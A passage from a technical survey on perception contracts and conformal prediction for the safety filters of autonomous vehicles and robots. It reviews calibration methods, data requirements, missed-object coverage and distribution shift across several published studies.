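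If perception conforms to the contract, the true state is in this set. For example, suppose tests show that a lane network's error always lies between −0.2 and 0.5. If the reading is 0.6, the true offset is between 0.1 and 0.8, and the controller can prepare for the worst case in that range. This works only if the contract closely fits the network's actual errors. With the widest correct contract from the lane example, [2x − 2, 2x + 2], a reading of 0 is compatible with every position in the lane.

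Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learn the inverse map directly from data. Their network receives a drone's own state and its estimate of a landing pad's position, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position or are unnecessarily large. If an ellipsoid is too large for a safe landing, the drone flies closer and measures again.

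Sun and colleagues tested this on a real drone that had to switch off its motors within a few centimetres of the pad's true position. It succeeded in all ten runs, while a version that accepted every estimate succeeded in only one. The perception software was a conventional marker detector, and most of its error came from a time lag between the camera and the system that tracked the drone. When they increased the lag by changing the camera's buffer from one image to five, the share of ellipsoids that did not contain the true position rose from 0.19% to 11.05%. This one change invalidated the contract, even though the camera and the detector were the same. The 0.19% figure cannot be exact if, as they report, each test had only about 300 measurements, but the increase is clear.

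Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the miss rate for new data from the same distribution. One term grows with the square root of the ratio of network parameters to training samples. With roughly 10,000 parameters and 5,000 samples, the limit could easily exceed 100%, so the measured miss rate is more useful evidence.

Miao and colleagues applied preimages to adaptive cruise control in a study released in September 2026 but written earlier. Their software selects the riskiest of the possible true states, such as the one with the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead, and gives the controller the readings that a perfect sensor would produce in that state. They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if perception conforms to the contract and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

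In practice, they trained a Bayesian neural network to estimate the true state from the perception output, rather than calculating the preimage from a contract. Such a network produces a range of answers instead of one. Its training data came from simulated drives in 20 kinds of weather and contained about 5,000 pairs. They then tested 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with learned perception it crashed or left its lane in 45, which were all the scenarios with bad weather.

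The correction made 33 of these 45 scenarios safe and added only 2.8% to the average completion time. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to non-conformance, because the logs contain moments when the true state was outside the estimated set. Non-conformance is probably only part of the explanation. On separate test data, the true state was outside the set in 8.8% of cases, so it may well have been outside the set in some of the safe scenarios too. The failures also depended heavily on the controller. Nine of the 12 occurred with one steering method, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same perception and correction.

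These contracts all concern errors in a fixed list of numbers. A contract could also cover missed objects if "no vehicle ahead" counted as a possible estimate. At long range, M(x) could include that estimate, because the car would still have time to brake if it detected the vehicle later. At short range, M(x) could not include it without violating correctness, because the controller would not brake. Conformance would then require the detector never to miss a nearby vehicle, and testers would have to establish this from data.

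### Error rates and weakest assumptions

Designers can calculate how likely an accident is even if a detector sometimes misses nearby objects. Mitra and colleagues describe several methods that start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a network reports each class for each true class. The entries become probabilities in a model of the whole system, including the controller and the vehicle's motion. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state. Because the entries are estimated from data, one of the methods gives a confidence interval for the result. Another, for object detectors, uses a separate matrix for each range of distances because detectors usually perform worse on distant objects.

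As with Han and colleagues' tracker, the result depends on whether misses in successive images are independent. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of images, and the car has three images in which to react. The car fails to react in one case in 8,000 if the misses are independent, but in one in 20 if the detector keeps missing the same pedestrian. An ordinary confusion matrix is the same in both situations. Mitra and colleagues list models that account for the sequence of images as future work.

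Designers can also work backward from the safety requirement to what perception has to achieve. A tool called PACTI derives this from the requirements for the whole system and for the controller. It can allow for occasional errors if the user specifies a minimum probability that the system meets its requirement.

A related method derives the weakest assumption about perception that still guarantees safety. Developers treat the network as if it could return any estimate at any time, then work out which sequences of estimates keep the system safe. In the lane example, the weakest assumption is that every estimate lies between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. This assumption does not depend on any particular network, so developers can use it as a requirement before they train one. Astorga and colleagues doubt that this is practical for complex systems, because the most general condition may be too complicated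 to write in a usable form.

The weakest assumption can also serve as a monitor while the vehicle is running. Since the monitor has no access to true states, the designers restrict the assumption to sequences of estimates alone. This makes it stricter, so it may reject some safe sequences.

### What a finite test can support

Suppose testers draw n images at random and find that a share p̂ of the estimates conform. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share p satisfies

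p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Hsieh and colleagues used 300 images per cell, so the true share could be about six percentage points below the measured one, at 90% confidence. Li and colleagues needed about 34,500 images for a margin of one point at 99.9% confidence. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the images are drawn. Their algorithm uses the same images to fit the contract and derive the guarantee, so a separate test set would be safer.

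Even if all 40,000 images in a test conform, the true rate of non-conformance could be as high as one in about 13,000, at 95% confidence. A perception system that processes 20 images a second could then produce a non-conforming estimate about every 11 minutes. To show that this happens less than once in 1,000 hours, testers would need more than 200 million independent labelled images with no failures. The simulated landings suggest that many such errors would do no harm, but the proof does not show which ones.

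The measured conformance rate also depends on how the testers choose the images. Li and colleagues' drone contract had 72.4% conformance on the original samples and 93.6% during the simulated flights. Another controller or a windier day might instead lead the drone into states where perception is worse. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading their conformance figures as the probability that the system is safe, because they do not know how the test images relate to those the vehicle will encounter. Simulators can supply almost unlimited labelled images, but these images may not look like real ones, which are expensive to label.

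Testers can make better use of a limited number of images by concentrating on the states where errors matter most. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that first replaces the network with a simple function and finds the states in which a wrong output would make a safe run unsafe. It then searches for images from those states that make the real network fail. This search can find dangerous errors that random sampling would probably miss, but it cannot measure how often they occur, because it deliberately selects harder images than the vehicle will usually see.

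## Conformal bounds on missed and misplaced objects

A perception contract starts from the errors a vehicle can tolerate, and testers then measure how often the network stays within them. Conformal prediction reverses this order. Engineers choose how often errors may exceed a margin, then use a set of labelled images to calculate how wide that margin has to be. They need no model of the camera and no assumption about the network. The result can serve as the error bound assumed in the worst-case proofs, although it holds only with the chosen probability. The basic method covers misplaced objects and has to be extended to cover missed ones.

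### From measured errors to a margin

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction. For the robot approaching a wall, engineers would set aside, say, 199 images that they did not use for training and measure the true distance d in each. They give each image a score, here d̂ − d, the amount by which the network overstates the distance. (Understating it only makes the robot stop early.) They sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one at rank

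k = ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉

where n is the number of calibration images, ε is the accepted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 199 and ε = 5%, k is 190. If the 190th score is 0.12 m, the filter subtracts 0.12 m from every new reading, and the corrected reading overstates the distance with a probability of at most 5%.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new image with any calibration image would not change the images' joint distribution. Under this assumption, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the 200 scores. It exceeds the 190th calibration score only if it ranks between 191 and 200, which has a probability of 10 in 200. This argument holds however good or poor the network is, but a poor network has larger scores and therefore gets a wider margin.

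The same formula shows how much data a margin needs. The rank k cannot exceed n, because there are only n scores to choose from, and (1 − ε)(n + 1) ≤ n rearranges to

n ≥ 1/ε − 1

Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% takes at least 99 calibration images, and guaranteeing one in a million takes 999,999. With fewer images, Barber and colleagues set the margin to infinity, and the robot could not move. A million frames from a few drives would not be enough, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene and are not exchangeable with frames from a new street.

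When the calibration set is the minimum size, the margin is the largest error in it, so the margin depends heavily on which images the engineers happened to draw. The 1% failure rate is an average over all the calibration sets they might have drawn. For 99 independent images, the true failure rate exceeds 2% in about 14% of such sets, and the engineers cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

### Bounding the share of an obstacle that the network misses

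A margin on one number suits a distance, but a segmentation network labels thousands of pixels and can get some of them right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalise the method from a yes-or-no failure to any bounded loss that can only fall as the output becomes more cautious. For segmentation, they keep every pixel to which the network gives a probability of at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ marks more pixels. The loss for one image is the false-negative rate, the share of the object's true pixels Y that the marked set C_λ leaves out:

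L(λ) = 1 − |Y ∩ C_λ| / |Y|

If R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration images and B is the largest possible loss (here 1), they choose the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α. The second term assigns the unseen image the maximum loss, so the average over all n + 1 images stays within α whatever the new loss is. Under exchangeability, the new image is no worse, on average, than the others. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the procedure reduces to split conformal prediction. The data requirement also has the same form as in split conformal prediction. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives it as n ≥ B/α − 1.

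Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps, growths in the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and a target false-negative rate of 10%. The rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

A false-negative rate of 10% can satisfy the guarantee in two ways that differ greatly for a safety filter. The network could miss a tenth of each obstacle's area, a geometric error that a margin can compensate for, or it could detect nine obstacles perfectly and miss a tenth one entirely, which no margin can fix. Engineers who need to distinguish these cases have to choose a loss that counts whole objects.

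### Objects that the detector never reports

An object detector proposes many boxes, gives each a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. Most early conformal methods for detectors left the threshold alone and widened the remaining boxes, which does not raise recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians, and a conformal margin makes 99% of the boxes around those 90 large enough. The reported coverage is 99%, but about 11 of the 100 pedestrians have no adequate box, because the detector missed ten and about one has a box that is still too small.

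In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) sort earlier methods by whether they count undetected objects. A 2024 method by Timans and colleagues reached 88% coverage against a 90% target on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, but only for objects detected above a fixed confidence threshold. A 2023 method for railway signals also fixed the threshold but counted missed signals, enlarging the remaining boxes until they covered those too. This fails in any image without a detection, because there is no box to enlarge, and two of the three detectors tested could not meet the target however much the boxes were enlarged. To count missed objects reliably, a method has to calibrate the confidence threshold rather than fix it in advance.

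### Calibrating threshold, boxes and labels in sequence

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) calibrate three parameters: the confidence threshold, the margin added to each box, and a cut-off that sets how many possible classes the system lists for each object. They calibrate the threshold first, because it determines which boxes are kept, and then calibrate the margin and the cut-off in parallel.

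Using the same images for both stages would normally break the exchangeability argument, because the second stage depends on a threshold that the first stage fitted to those images. Andéol and colleagues solve this by computing two thresholds. The deployed threshold includes the allowance for the unseen image. They calibrate the margins and class lists with a second threshold that omits this allowance, which makes it slightly stricter, so it keeps fewer boxes. The resulting margins are also large enough for the deployed detector.

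The test used 5,000 COCO images, half for calibration and half for testing. The allowed error was 2% for the threshold stage and 5% each for boxes and classes, which gives a combined limit of 10% for the last two. With the DETR detector, the system kept 19 or 26 boxes per image, depending on the loss used for the threshold. When the loss counted an object as missed unless a widened box contained all of it, the average share of missed objects was 4.9% and the sides of the boxes grew by 58%. When the loss measured only the uncovered part of each object's area, the boxes grew by just 6%. The smaller boxes come with a weaker guarantee, since the uncovered 5% could be a person's outstretched arm.

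Computing these losses requires pairing each real object with a predicted box, and the results depend strongly on the pairing rule. The table compares the best configurations Andéol and colleagues found for each rule at the combined 10% limit.

| Rule for pairing objects with boxes | Growth of box sides | Classes listed per object |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the boxes | ×29.1 | 46.8 |
| Margin needed to cover the object | ×1.06 | 44.3 |
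| Probability given to the true class | ×15.2 | 1.0 |
| Mixture of margin and probability | ×1.40 | 8.7 |

A list of 44 of COCO's 80 classes is nearly useless to a filter whose margin depends on the type of obstacle. Only the mixture gives both boxes and lists of moderate size.

The method accounts for missed objects indirectly. The loss for the threshold stage only compares the number of boxes with the number of objects, so in an image with a car and two pedestrians, three boxes on the car would satisfy it. In the box stage, the software pairs each pedestrian with the nearest remaining box and records a loss if the widened box does not cover the pedestrian. However, several objects may share a box, so a pedestrian the detector missed counts as covered if the car's widened box reaches that far.

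A safety filter also needs the distance to an object, and a box gives only a rectangle in the image. AEGIS, for example, fits its ellipsoid to the largest cluster of depth points inside the box. If the box belongs to the car and the pedestrian stands in front of one corner, the largest cluster is the car, so AEGIS fits the ellipsoid to the car rather than the pedestrian. Widening a box lets in more of the background, which makes the fitted shape less reliable. The depth step would need its own calibration.

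Taylor and colleagues reran the published code with another detector, YOLOv8x, and their results show how conformal calibration can compensate for a software fault. The numbers of boxes and classes closely matched the original ones, but the box margins were smaller. In three of the four configurations they tried, boxes grew by factors of 1.2 to 2.6, compared with 3.9 to 6.1 in the original. They concluded that the most likely cause was a step that misplaces boxes when the software processes several images of different sizes together. On a small test set, turning this step on raised the growth factor from 1.24 to 4.70. The original error rates were still close to their targets because the calibration images had passed through the same faulty step, so calibration had widened the margins to cover the misplaced boxes. If engineers calibrated on single images and then deployed the software on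 batches, the margins would be far too small.

### The price in false alarms

Lowering the confidence threshold finds more objects but also produces more boxes with nothing in them. Each empty box gives the filter another obstacle to avoid, and with enough of them the robot cannot move. Andéol and colleagues guarantee only recall. They explain that precision, the share of reported boxes that are real, rises and falls irregularly as the threshold changes, so their method cannot usefully control it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss varies this way, standard risk control can miss its target by any amount.

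One remedy is to replace the irregular loss with the smallest steadily falling curve that lies above it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) tried this on COCO, with a loss that penalised both missed objects and long lists of boxes. The share of random splits in which the test loss exceeded the target fell from 48% to 2%, but the average list grew from 5.1 to 12.6 boxes. A rate near 48% is normal for a method that meets its target exactly on average, since it will exceed the target in about half of all splits. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develops guarantees for irregular losses directly and applies them to the share of marked pixels that are wrong in tumour images. In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026), the software adds boxes in order of confidence, seeking the shortest list that still covers enough of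 an object. Its test covers only "eligible" pairs of images and objects, so the result does not measure recall for every object in the photographs.

Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, bound false positives by shrinking the region a network marks. They aimed for wrongly marked pixels to make up at most 1% of the original region in 90% of polyp images. The method met this target, but the shrunken region kept only 53% of the original area and lost about 40% of the correctly marked pixels. Shrinking a marked obstacle this way would remove real parts of it. The method would make more sense for a network that marks free floor, because a false positive there is an obstacle mistaken for open space. Even then, 1% of a large floor area could hide a small obstacle completely.

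Engineers can also account for calibration while training the network. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) found that calibrating an already trained polyp network to miss at most 1% of polyp pixels could make it mark up to 80% of healthy pixels as polyp. Their training method splits each batch of images in half, using one half to set the threshold that keeps misses at the target rate and the other to measure false positives at that threshold. Because the threshold always equals the network's score for one particular pixel, the software can calculate how changing the network's weights will move the threshold, and it adjusts the weights to reduce false positives. Calibrating again on fresh data after training restores the guarantee. The method reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the target miss rate, without raising misses above the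 target.

None of this work establishes how many phantom obstacles a robot can tolerate, which depends on where they appear. A phantom in the lane can trigger emergency braking, as Ganiuly and colleagues saw in their simulator, but one beside the road may have no effect.

### When the average hides the fog

Suppose 95% of a car's images show clear weather and 5% show fog, and the margin covers the true distance in every clear image but in only 80% of the foggy ones. The overall coverage is 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 80% = 99%, which meets a conformal guarantee with a 1% failure rate. But fog lasts for hours, and while the car drives through it, the margin fails in one image out of five.

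Statisticians call the overall figure marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require 99% for every possible input, including each foggy image. Barber and colleagues recount that Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved this impossible without assumptions about the data. A method that achieved it for every distribution would need margins of infinite expected length at almost every input, except those that recur exactly with positive probability. The camera almost never captures the same image twice, so engineers cannot learn the error at that image from repeated measurements. Unless they assume that similar images have similar errors, they cannot rule out a sudden jump in error between them.

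A weaker aim is to keep the failure rate at or below ε in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all images. Barber and colleagues show that a method with an overall failure rate of εδ achieves this, because even if all its failures fell in one such group, that group's failure rate would be at most ε. For a 1% failure rate in every group at least as common as fog in the example, the overall rate has to be 0.05%. That takes 1,999 calibration images, and the resulting margin is close to the largest error among them, even on a clear day. Barber and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it must protect every group of that size.

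A group is much easier to protect if the designers can name it in advance. With 99 foggy images, they can calculate a separate margin for fog. They would have to collect nearly 2,000 mixed images to find that many, which is about as much data as they would need to protect an unnamed group, but the robot then has to be cautious only in fog.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, calibrated a classifier of skin conditions that met its coverage target overall. Coverage was above the target for harmless moles, the common case, but below it for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They also calibrated a tumour classifier on images from some clinics and tested it on images from others. Coverage fell below the target until they recalibrated with 1,000 images from the new clinics.

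### Calibrating for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues measured the effect of weather on missed road users. They left the YOLOv8x detector unchanged and calibrated its confidence threshold so that, on average, it would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the object enough and had the right broad class, such as vehicle or person, so misplaced or misclassified boxes could not make up for missed objects, as they can when boxes are merely counted.

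On DAWN, a set of about 900 usable traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the miss rate was between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On the larger driving dataset BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought this back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so a safety filter that treated each false alarm as an obstacle would probably never let the car move.

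The 20% limit is very loose, but it cannot be tightened much. Taylor and colleagues report that the detector misses 11% to 18% of the objects even at the lowest threshold they used. A conformal method can choose only among the boxes a network proposes, so it cannot add missing ones. For a limit of 10%, the calculation would correctly return no valid threshold, and the engineers would need a better detector or another sensor.

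The miss rate also weighs every object in an image equally. Overlooking the pedestrian directly ahead raises it by the same amount as overlooking a parked car 100 m away. A loss that counted only objects within braking distance would suit the filter better, but engineers would have to gather enough calibration images containing such objects.

Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably recognise fog from the camera alone, so they propose a rule that needs no weather labels. The user sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. A second model estimates the probability that each box is real, and the system keeps the box if that probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. In fog, where the detector was weakest, 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real, so the estimates were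 too low. They plan to add a conformal limit on misses to this rule but have not yet tested it.

### Adapting the threshold to the image

*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) also avoids labels for the conditions. For each image, the method adds up the probabilities of all pixels and keeps the smallest set that holds a calibrated share of the total. The cut-off for a single pixel therefore falls automatically when the network is unsure. An ordinary segmentation threshold, which keeps every pixel above a fixed probability, may keep very few pixels in such an image. The best version of the method first corrects the network's probabilities, then sorts images into groups by their total probability and calibrates each group separately.

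On polyp images with a 90% target, ordinary risk control found 90% of the polyp pixels on average, but the result for a single image differed from 90% by an average of 15.7 percentage points. The best adaptive version reduced this to 10.1 points, which still leaves some images well below the target. The grouping relies on the network's probabilities, so an image in which the network assigns a real obstacle a very low probability can end up in the same group as images with very little to find.

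Choosing a separate threshold for each image may not carry over to detecting road users. Taylor and colleagues tried to predict the best threshold from an image's pixels, the pattern of confidence scores and the detector's internal features. All three methods failed tests whose criteria the team had set in advance. Choosing each image's best threshold in hindsight reduced the combined penalty for misses and false alarms, but on BDD100K the team attributed 87% to 91% of that reduction to chance.

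## Conformal bounds over a whole run of the robot

A conformal margin with a 1% failure rate fails to cover the true value in about one image out of a hundred. A robot processes hundreds of images in a single run, and one failure at the wrong moment can lead to a collision. If failures were independent, the probability of at least one in 100 images would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A camera that records 20 images a second produces 100 images in five seconds.

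Failures within a run are not independent, because a chair that the detector misses in one frame usually looks much the same in the next. If each run has 100 images, a per-image failure rate of 1% could mean that every image fails in 1% of runs and none fail in the rest, or that every run contains exactly one failure. The per-image guarantee allows both, so it barely limits the share of runs with a failure.

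Engineers could bound the failure probability for a whole run by making the per-image guarantee much stricter, because the probability of any failure in a run is at most the sum of the probabilities for its images, whether or not they are independent. To keep the probability of failure below 1% for a ten-minute run of 12,000 images, they would need about 1.2 million calibration images, and every image in the new run would have to be exchangeable with them.

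In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) apply a per-image guarantee to a shield, a safety filter for systems that choose among a finite set of actions. In their case study, neural networks guide aircraft along taxiways. For each observation, a conformal set contains the true state with a chosen probability, and the shield uses this set to restrict the actions. They also prove a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, but only for agents with perfect perception.

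Calibrating on whole runs is more efficient. Engineers can score each run by its largest error and take the conformal quantile of those scores. With 99 calibration runs, they get a margin that holds throughout a new run with 99% probability, however strongly the errors within a run depend on each other. The new run must still be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and adding the margin can break that exchangeability.

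### How a margin changes what the robot sees

Suppose a robot passes close to a chair during calibration and sees it only from the side. The engineers measure the detector's errors and add a margin. The margin makes the gap too narrow, so the robot goes round the other way and sees the back of the chair, where the detector's errors are larger. The margin was calculated from views the robot no longer has. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. Collecting data on the new route does not necessarily solve the problem, because it produces a different margin, which may change the route again.

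*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which this circularity makes a safe system unsafe. The error is in a learned model of motion rather than in perception. The state x must stay at or above zero. The learned model is ẋ = u, but the real system follows ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so a positive command lowers x instead of raising it. During calibration the command is always negative, so x rises and every run is safe.

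The engineers use these runs to calculate a margin r for the model's error and put it into a barrier filter. At x = 0, the filter requires u ≥ r, because a positive command moves the learned model away from the boundary, but the same command pushes the real system out of the safe set. The model's error at that point is 2u, which is at least twice the margin. A larger margin would not help, because the command and the error would grow with it.

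In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) found signs of the same problem in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre. They trained five neural networks to approximate the reachability value function, each with its own evasive policy, and used conformal prediction to set how early the car would switch from its ordinary controller to the evasive one. The car switched earliest with the network that had the largest conformal correction, yet it had safety violations in 22% of 50 trials. With the network that had the smallest correction, the rate was 2%, and without a filter it was 46%.

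Tabbara and colleagues suggest that early switching put the evasive policy into situations it had not met in training. A simpler explanation may be that the network with the largest correction was the worst one, since the correction measures how much a network overestimates safety. Violations did rise with the correction across the five networks. But the researchers also found that making the same network more cautious did not reliably reduce its violations, which fits their explanation better, although they ran only 50 trials per setting.

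Their remedy is to choose the switching rule first and then test it, unchanged, on new runs. A filter that combined all five networks had violations in 2 of 50 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. This kind of certificate requires no theory about how the data shift, but it applies only to the tested rule, so engineers need new runs whenever they change the margin.

### Scoring a room by its worst view

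Dixit and colleagues avoid the circularity by calibrating for every view the robot might have, whichever route it takes. They treat a whole room as one calibration example. They simulated 400 rooms, each 8 by 8 m with one to five chairs placed at random. In each room, they ran 3DETR, a pretrained network that draws 3D boxes around objects, from 2,000 fixed positions.

If A_s is the space filled by the true boxes of the chairs visible from position s, and B_s is the space filled by the predicted boxes, the score of a room is

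U = min{q : A_s ⊆ B_s + q for every position s}

where B_s + q means that every predicted box grows by q on each side. One bad view is therefore enough to give the room a high score.

Dixit and colleagues wanted at least 85% of new rooms to be safe. They also wanted 99% confidence that their particular calibration set achieves this, instead of a guarantee that holds only on average over possible sets. With 400 rooms, this meant calibrating to a failure rate of about 11% instead of 15%, which gave a margin of 0.73 m. In a new room from the same distribution, the enlarged boxes cover every visible chair from all 2,000 positions with at least 85% probability. The guarantee holds for any route among those positions because it already covers the worst of them.

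The score also accounts for missed objects. The remaining boxes have to grow until they cover any missed chair, as with the railway signals, and a view with chairs but no boxes gives the room an infinite score. A few such rooms do not harm the calibration, but if they made up more than about 11% of the calibration set, the margin would be infinite and the robot could not move.

A margin of 0.73 m around every box blocks much of an 8-metre room. To recover space, the software keeps a region marked as occupied only if the enlarged boxes from every view so far have covered it. The boxes cover different parts of the free space in each view, so the occupied region shrinks within a few steps. The chairs stay inside it as long as every view's boxes contain them. This rule would be dangerous without the worst-view guarantee, because if the boxes from a single view leave out part of a chair, the software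 removes that part from the occupied region for the rest of the run.

A planner then receives the free space, treats hidden areas as unknown, and rejects any movement that would make a collision unavoidable. The robot can therefore handle occlusion without needing the detector to find hidden chairs.

For comparison, Dixit and colleagues calibrated a second system on errors averaged over rooms and positions. They tested both systems in 100 new simulated rooms, then changed the planner to give ten times more weight to the remaining distance to the goal. This moved the robot's positions further from the calibration distribution.

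| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with part of an obstacle marked free | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average view | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average view | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst view | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst view | 10 | 2% | 0% |

With average-view calibration, the new planner led to more perception failures but fewer collisions, so a change of route can reduce collisions even when it makes perception worse. With worst-view calibration, both planners stayed far below the 15% limit.

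The hardware test used a four-legged robot and 30 arrangements of chairs in one real room. With the average-view margin of only 0.02 m, the software marked part of a chair as free space in every run, and the robot had a collision in half of them. With the worst-view margin of 0.73 m, 27 of the 30 runs (90%) were safe. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%, so the test does not confirm the 15% target by itself. The guarantee also did not strictly apply to these runs, because the calibration images came from a simulator and the real layouts had up to eight chairs, compared with at most five in calibration.

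The margin reduced the usable space moderately. The narrowest passages were about 1.8 m wide, and the margin left the robot about 0.4 m of that. Fine-tuning the detector on half of the 400 rooms and calibrating on the other half reduced the margin to 0.64 m. With 300 rooms for tuning and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m, and the share of simulated runs that reached the goal fell from 94% to 76%.

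The method works only if obstacles stay still. If a person walked into space that the software had already marked as free, the intersection rule would keep marking it as free. The rooms must also come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, so a robot calibrated in rooms with chairs has no guarantee in rooms with glass tables.

Finally, the detector could fail at a position between the 2,000 samples. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes work that extends a bound from sampled states to the states between them by assuming that the sensor's output and the estimate vary continuously. This assumption is doubtful for an object detector, which drops a box abruptly when its confidence falls below the threshold.

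### Conformal margins in barrier functions

A barrier filter can use a conformal margin in place of a worst-case error bound. Yang and co-authors introduced this idea in 2023. According to *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026), the 2023 filter uses conformal sets derived from noisy sensor measurements and provides a probabilistic guarantee without assuming any particular noise distribution.

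That work concerned errors in the robot's own state. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (Dong, Wu and Fang, 2026) applies the method to the shapes of obstacles. Like AEGIS, its system fits an ellipsoid to each obstacle's measured points. The score is the smallest factor by which the ellipsoid must grow to contain all the obstacle's true points. The system multiplies every axis by √Δ, where Δ is the conformal quantile of these factors. A quadratic program then keeps the robot's own ellipsoid clear of the enlarged ones, and an additional barrier keeps the set of permitted commands from becoming empty.

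This calibration could correct a fitting rule that regularly cuts off the neck of a bottle, because the true points in the calibration data include the neck. Resizing an ellipsoid fitted around the wrong object would not correct it. The coverage theorem also applies to only one obstacle at a time. With 95% coverage per obstacle and independent errors, about 40% of scenes with ten obstacles would have at least one that isn't fully covered. The robot also fits new ellipsoids as it moves, which creates more chances for incomplete coverage over a run. Dong and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

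Suganda and Hu calibrate on whole runs. In their simulation, one robot follows another and has to keep it in the camera's view, at a distance of 0.3 to 3 m. The follower's perception is least accurate when the leader is near the edge of the image, where even a small error can make the follower lose sight of it. They divide the estimated states into three regions by how close the follower is to breaking a constraint. In each calibration run, the score for a region is the largest error during the time spent there.

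They accept a failure rate of 1% in the most dangerous region, 10% in the middle one and 45% in the safest. The margin q̂ is the corresponding quantile of the region's scores, blended smoothly near the borders between regions. If h changes by at most L per unit of error, the filter enforces the barrier condition on

h̃(x̂) = h(x̂) − L·q̂

so h̃ ≥ 0 at the estimate implies h ≥ 0 at the true state whenever the margin holds. In 100 trials per method, the follower kept the leader in view in 95% of trials with this filter and in 4% with a filter that ignored perception error. One fixed margin taken from the safest region gave 23%. A fixed margin from the most dangerous region gave 73%, because the quadratic program often had no solution.

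The proven success rate is much lower than 95%. A run may pass through all three regions, so the proof adds up their failure rates and guarantees only 1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45) = 44%. Suganda and Hu explain that an error well inside the safe set rarely does harm, although the proof counts it as a failure.

Even the 44% depends on the assumption that the same controller produced the calibration runs and the new run. The controller includes the margin, which the engineers do not know until they finish calibrating. They could run the finished filter on new data to check whether the margin still holds, but the proof does not include that step.

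### Allowing for a limited shift

Robust conformal prediction keeps its guarantee when the new data differ from the calibration data, provided that the engineers can bound how much the data differ. One option is to assume that no error grows by more than r, and add r to the margin. This does not help with an object that the detector finds in clear air but misses in fog, since the error jumps from a few centimetres to infinity. Alternatively, the engineers can assume a limit on how much the probability of any event changes. If the limit is 3 percentage points, they would calibrate to a 2% failure rate to guarantee 5% on the new data. If it is 5 points or more, no finite margin is guaranteed to be enough.

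In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to keep r small by tracking changes in conditions. They assume the robot can measure a property of its surroundings, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model trained on data from many conditions produces synthetic prediction errors for the conditions just measured. The software calculates a conformal margin from these errors and adds a correction for how much they differ from real ones.

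To estimate that difference, they use either a few real trajectories from the same conditions or a mathematical bound based on the model's accuracy on held-out data. If they have no data for some conditions, they pool data from the most similar ones. Pooling is the weakest step, because conditions that look similar by the chosen measure may not produce similar errors.

In the experiments, a simulated vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles in a corridor. Five of the ten shifted environments supplied training data for the generative model. A planner with a margin from the original environment often violated the safety distance when it had to plan the whole route in advance. Synthetic data without the correction also led to violations. With the correction, the planner met the 90% safety target in all ten environments.

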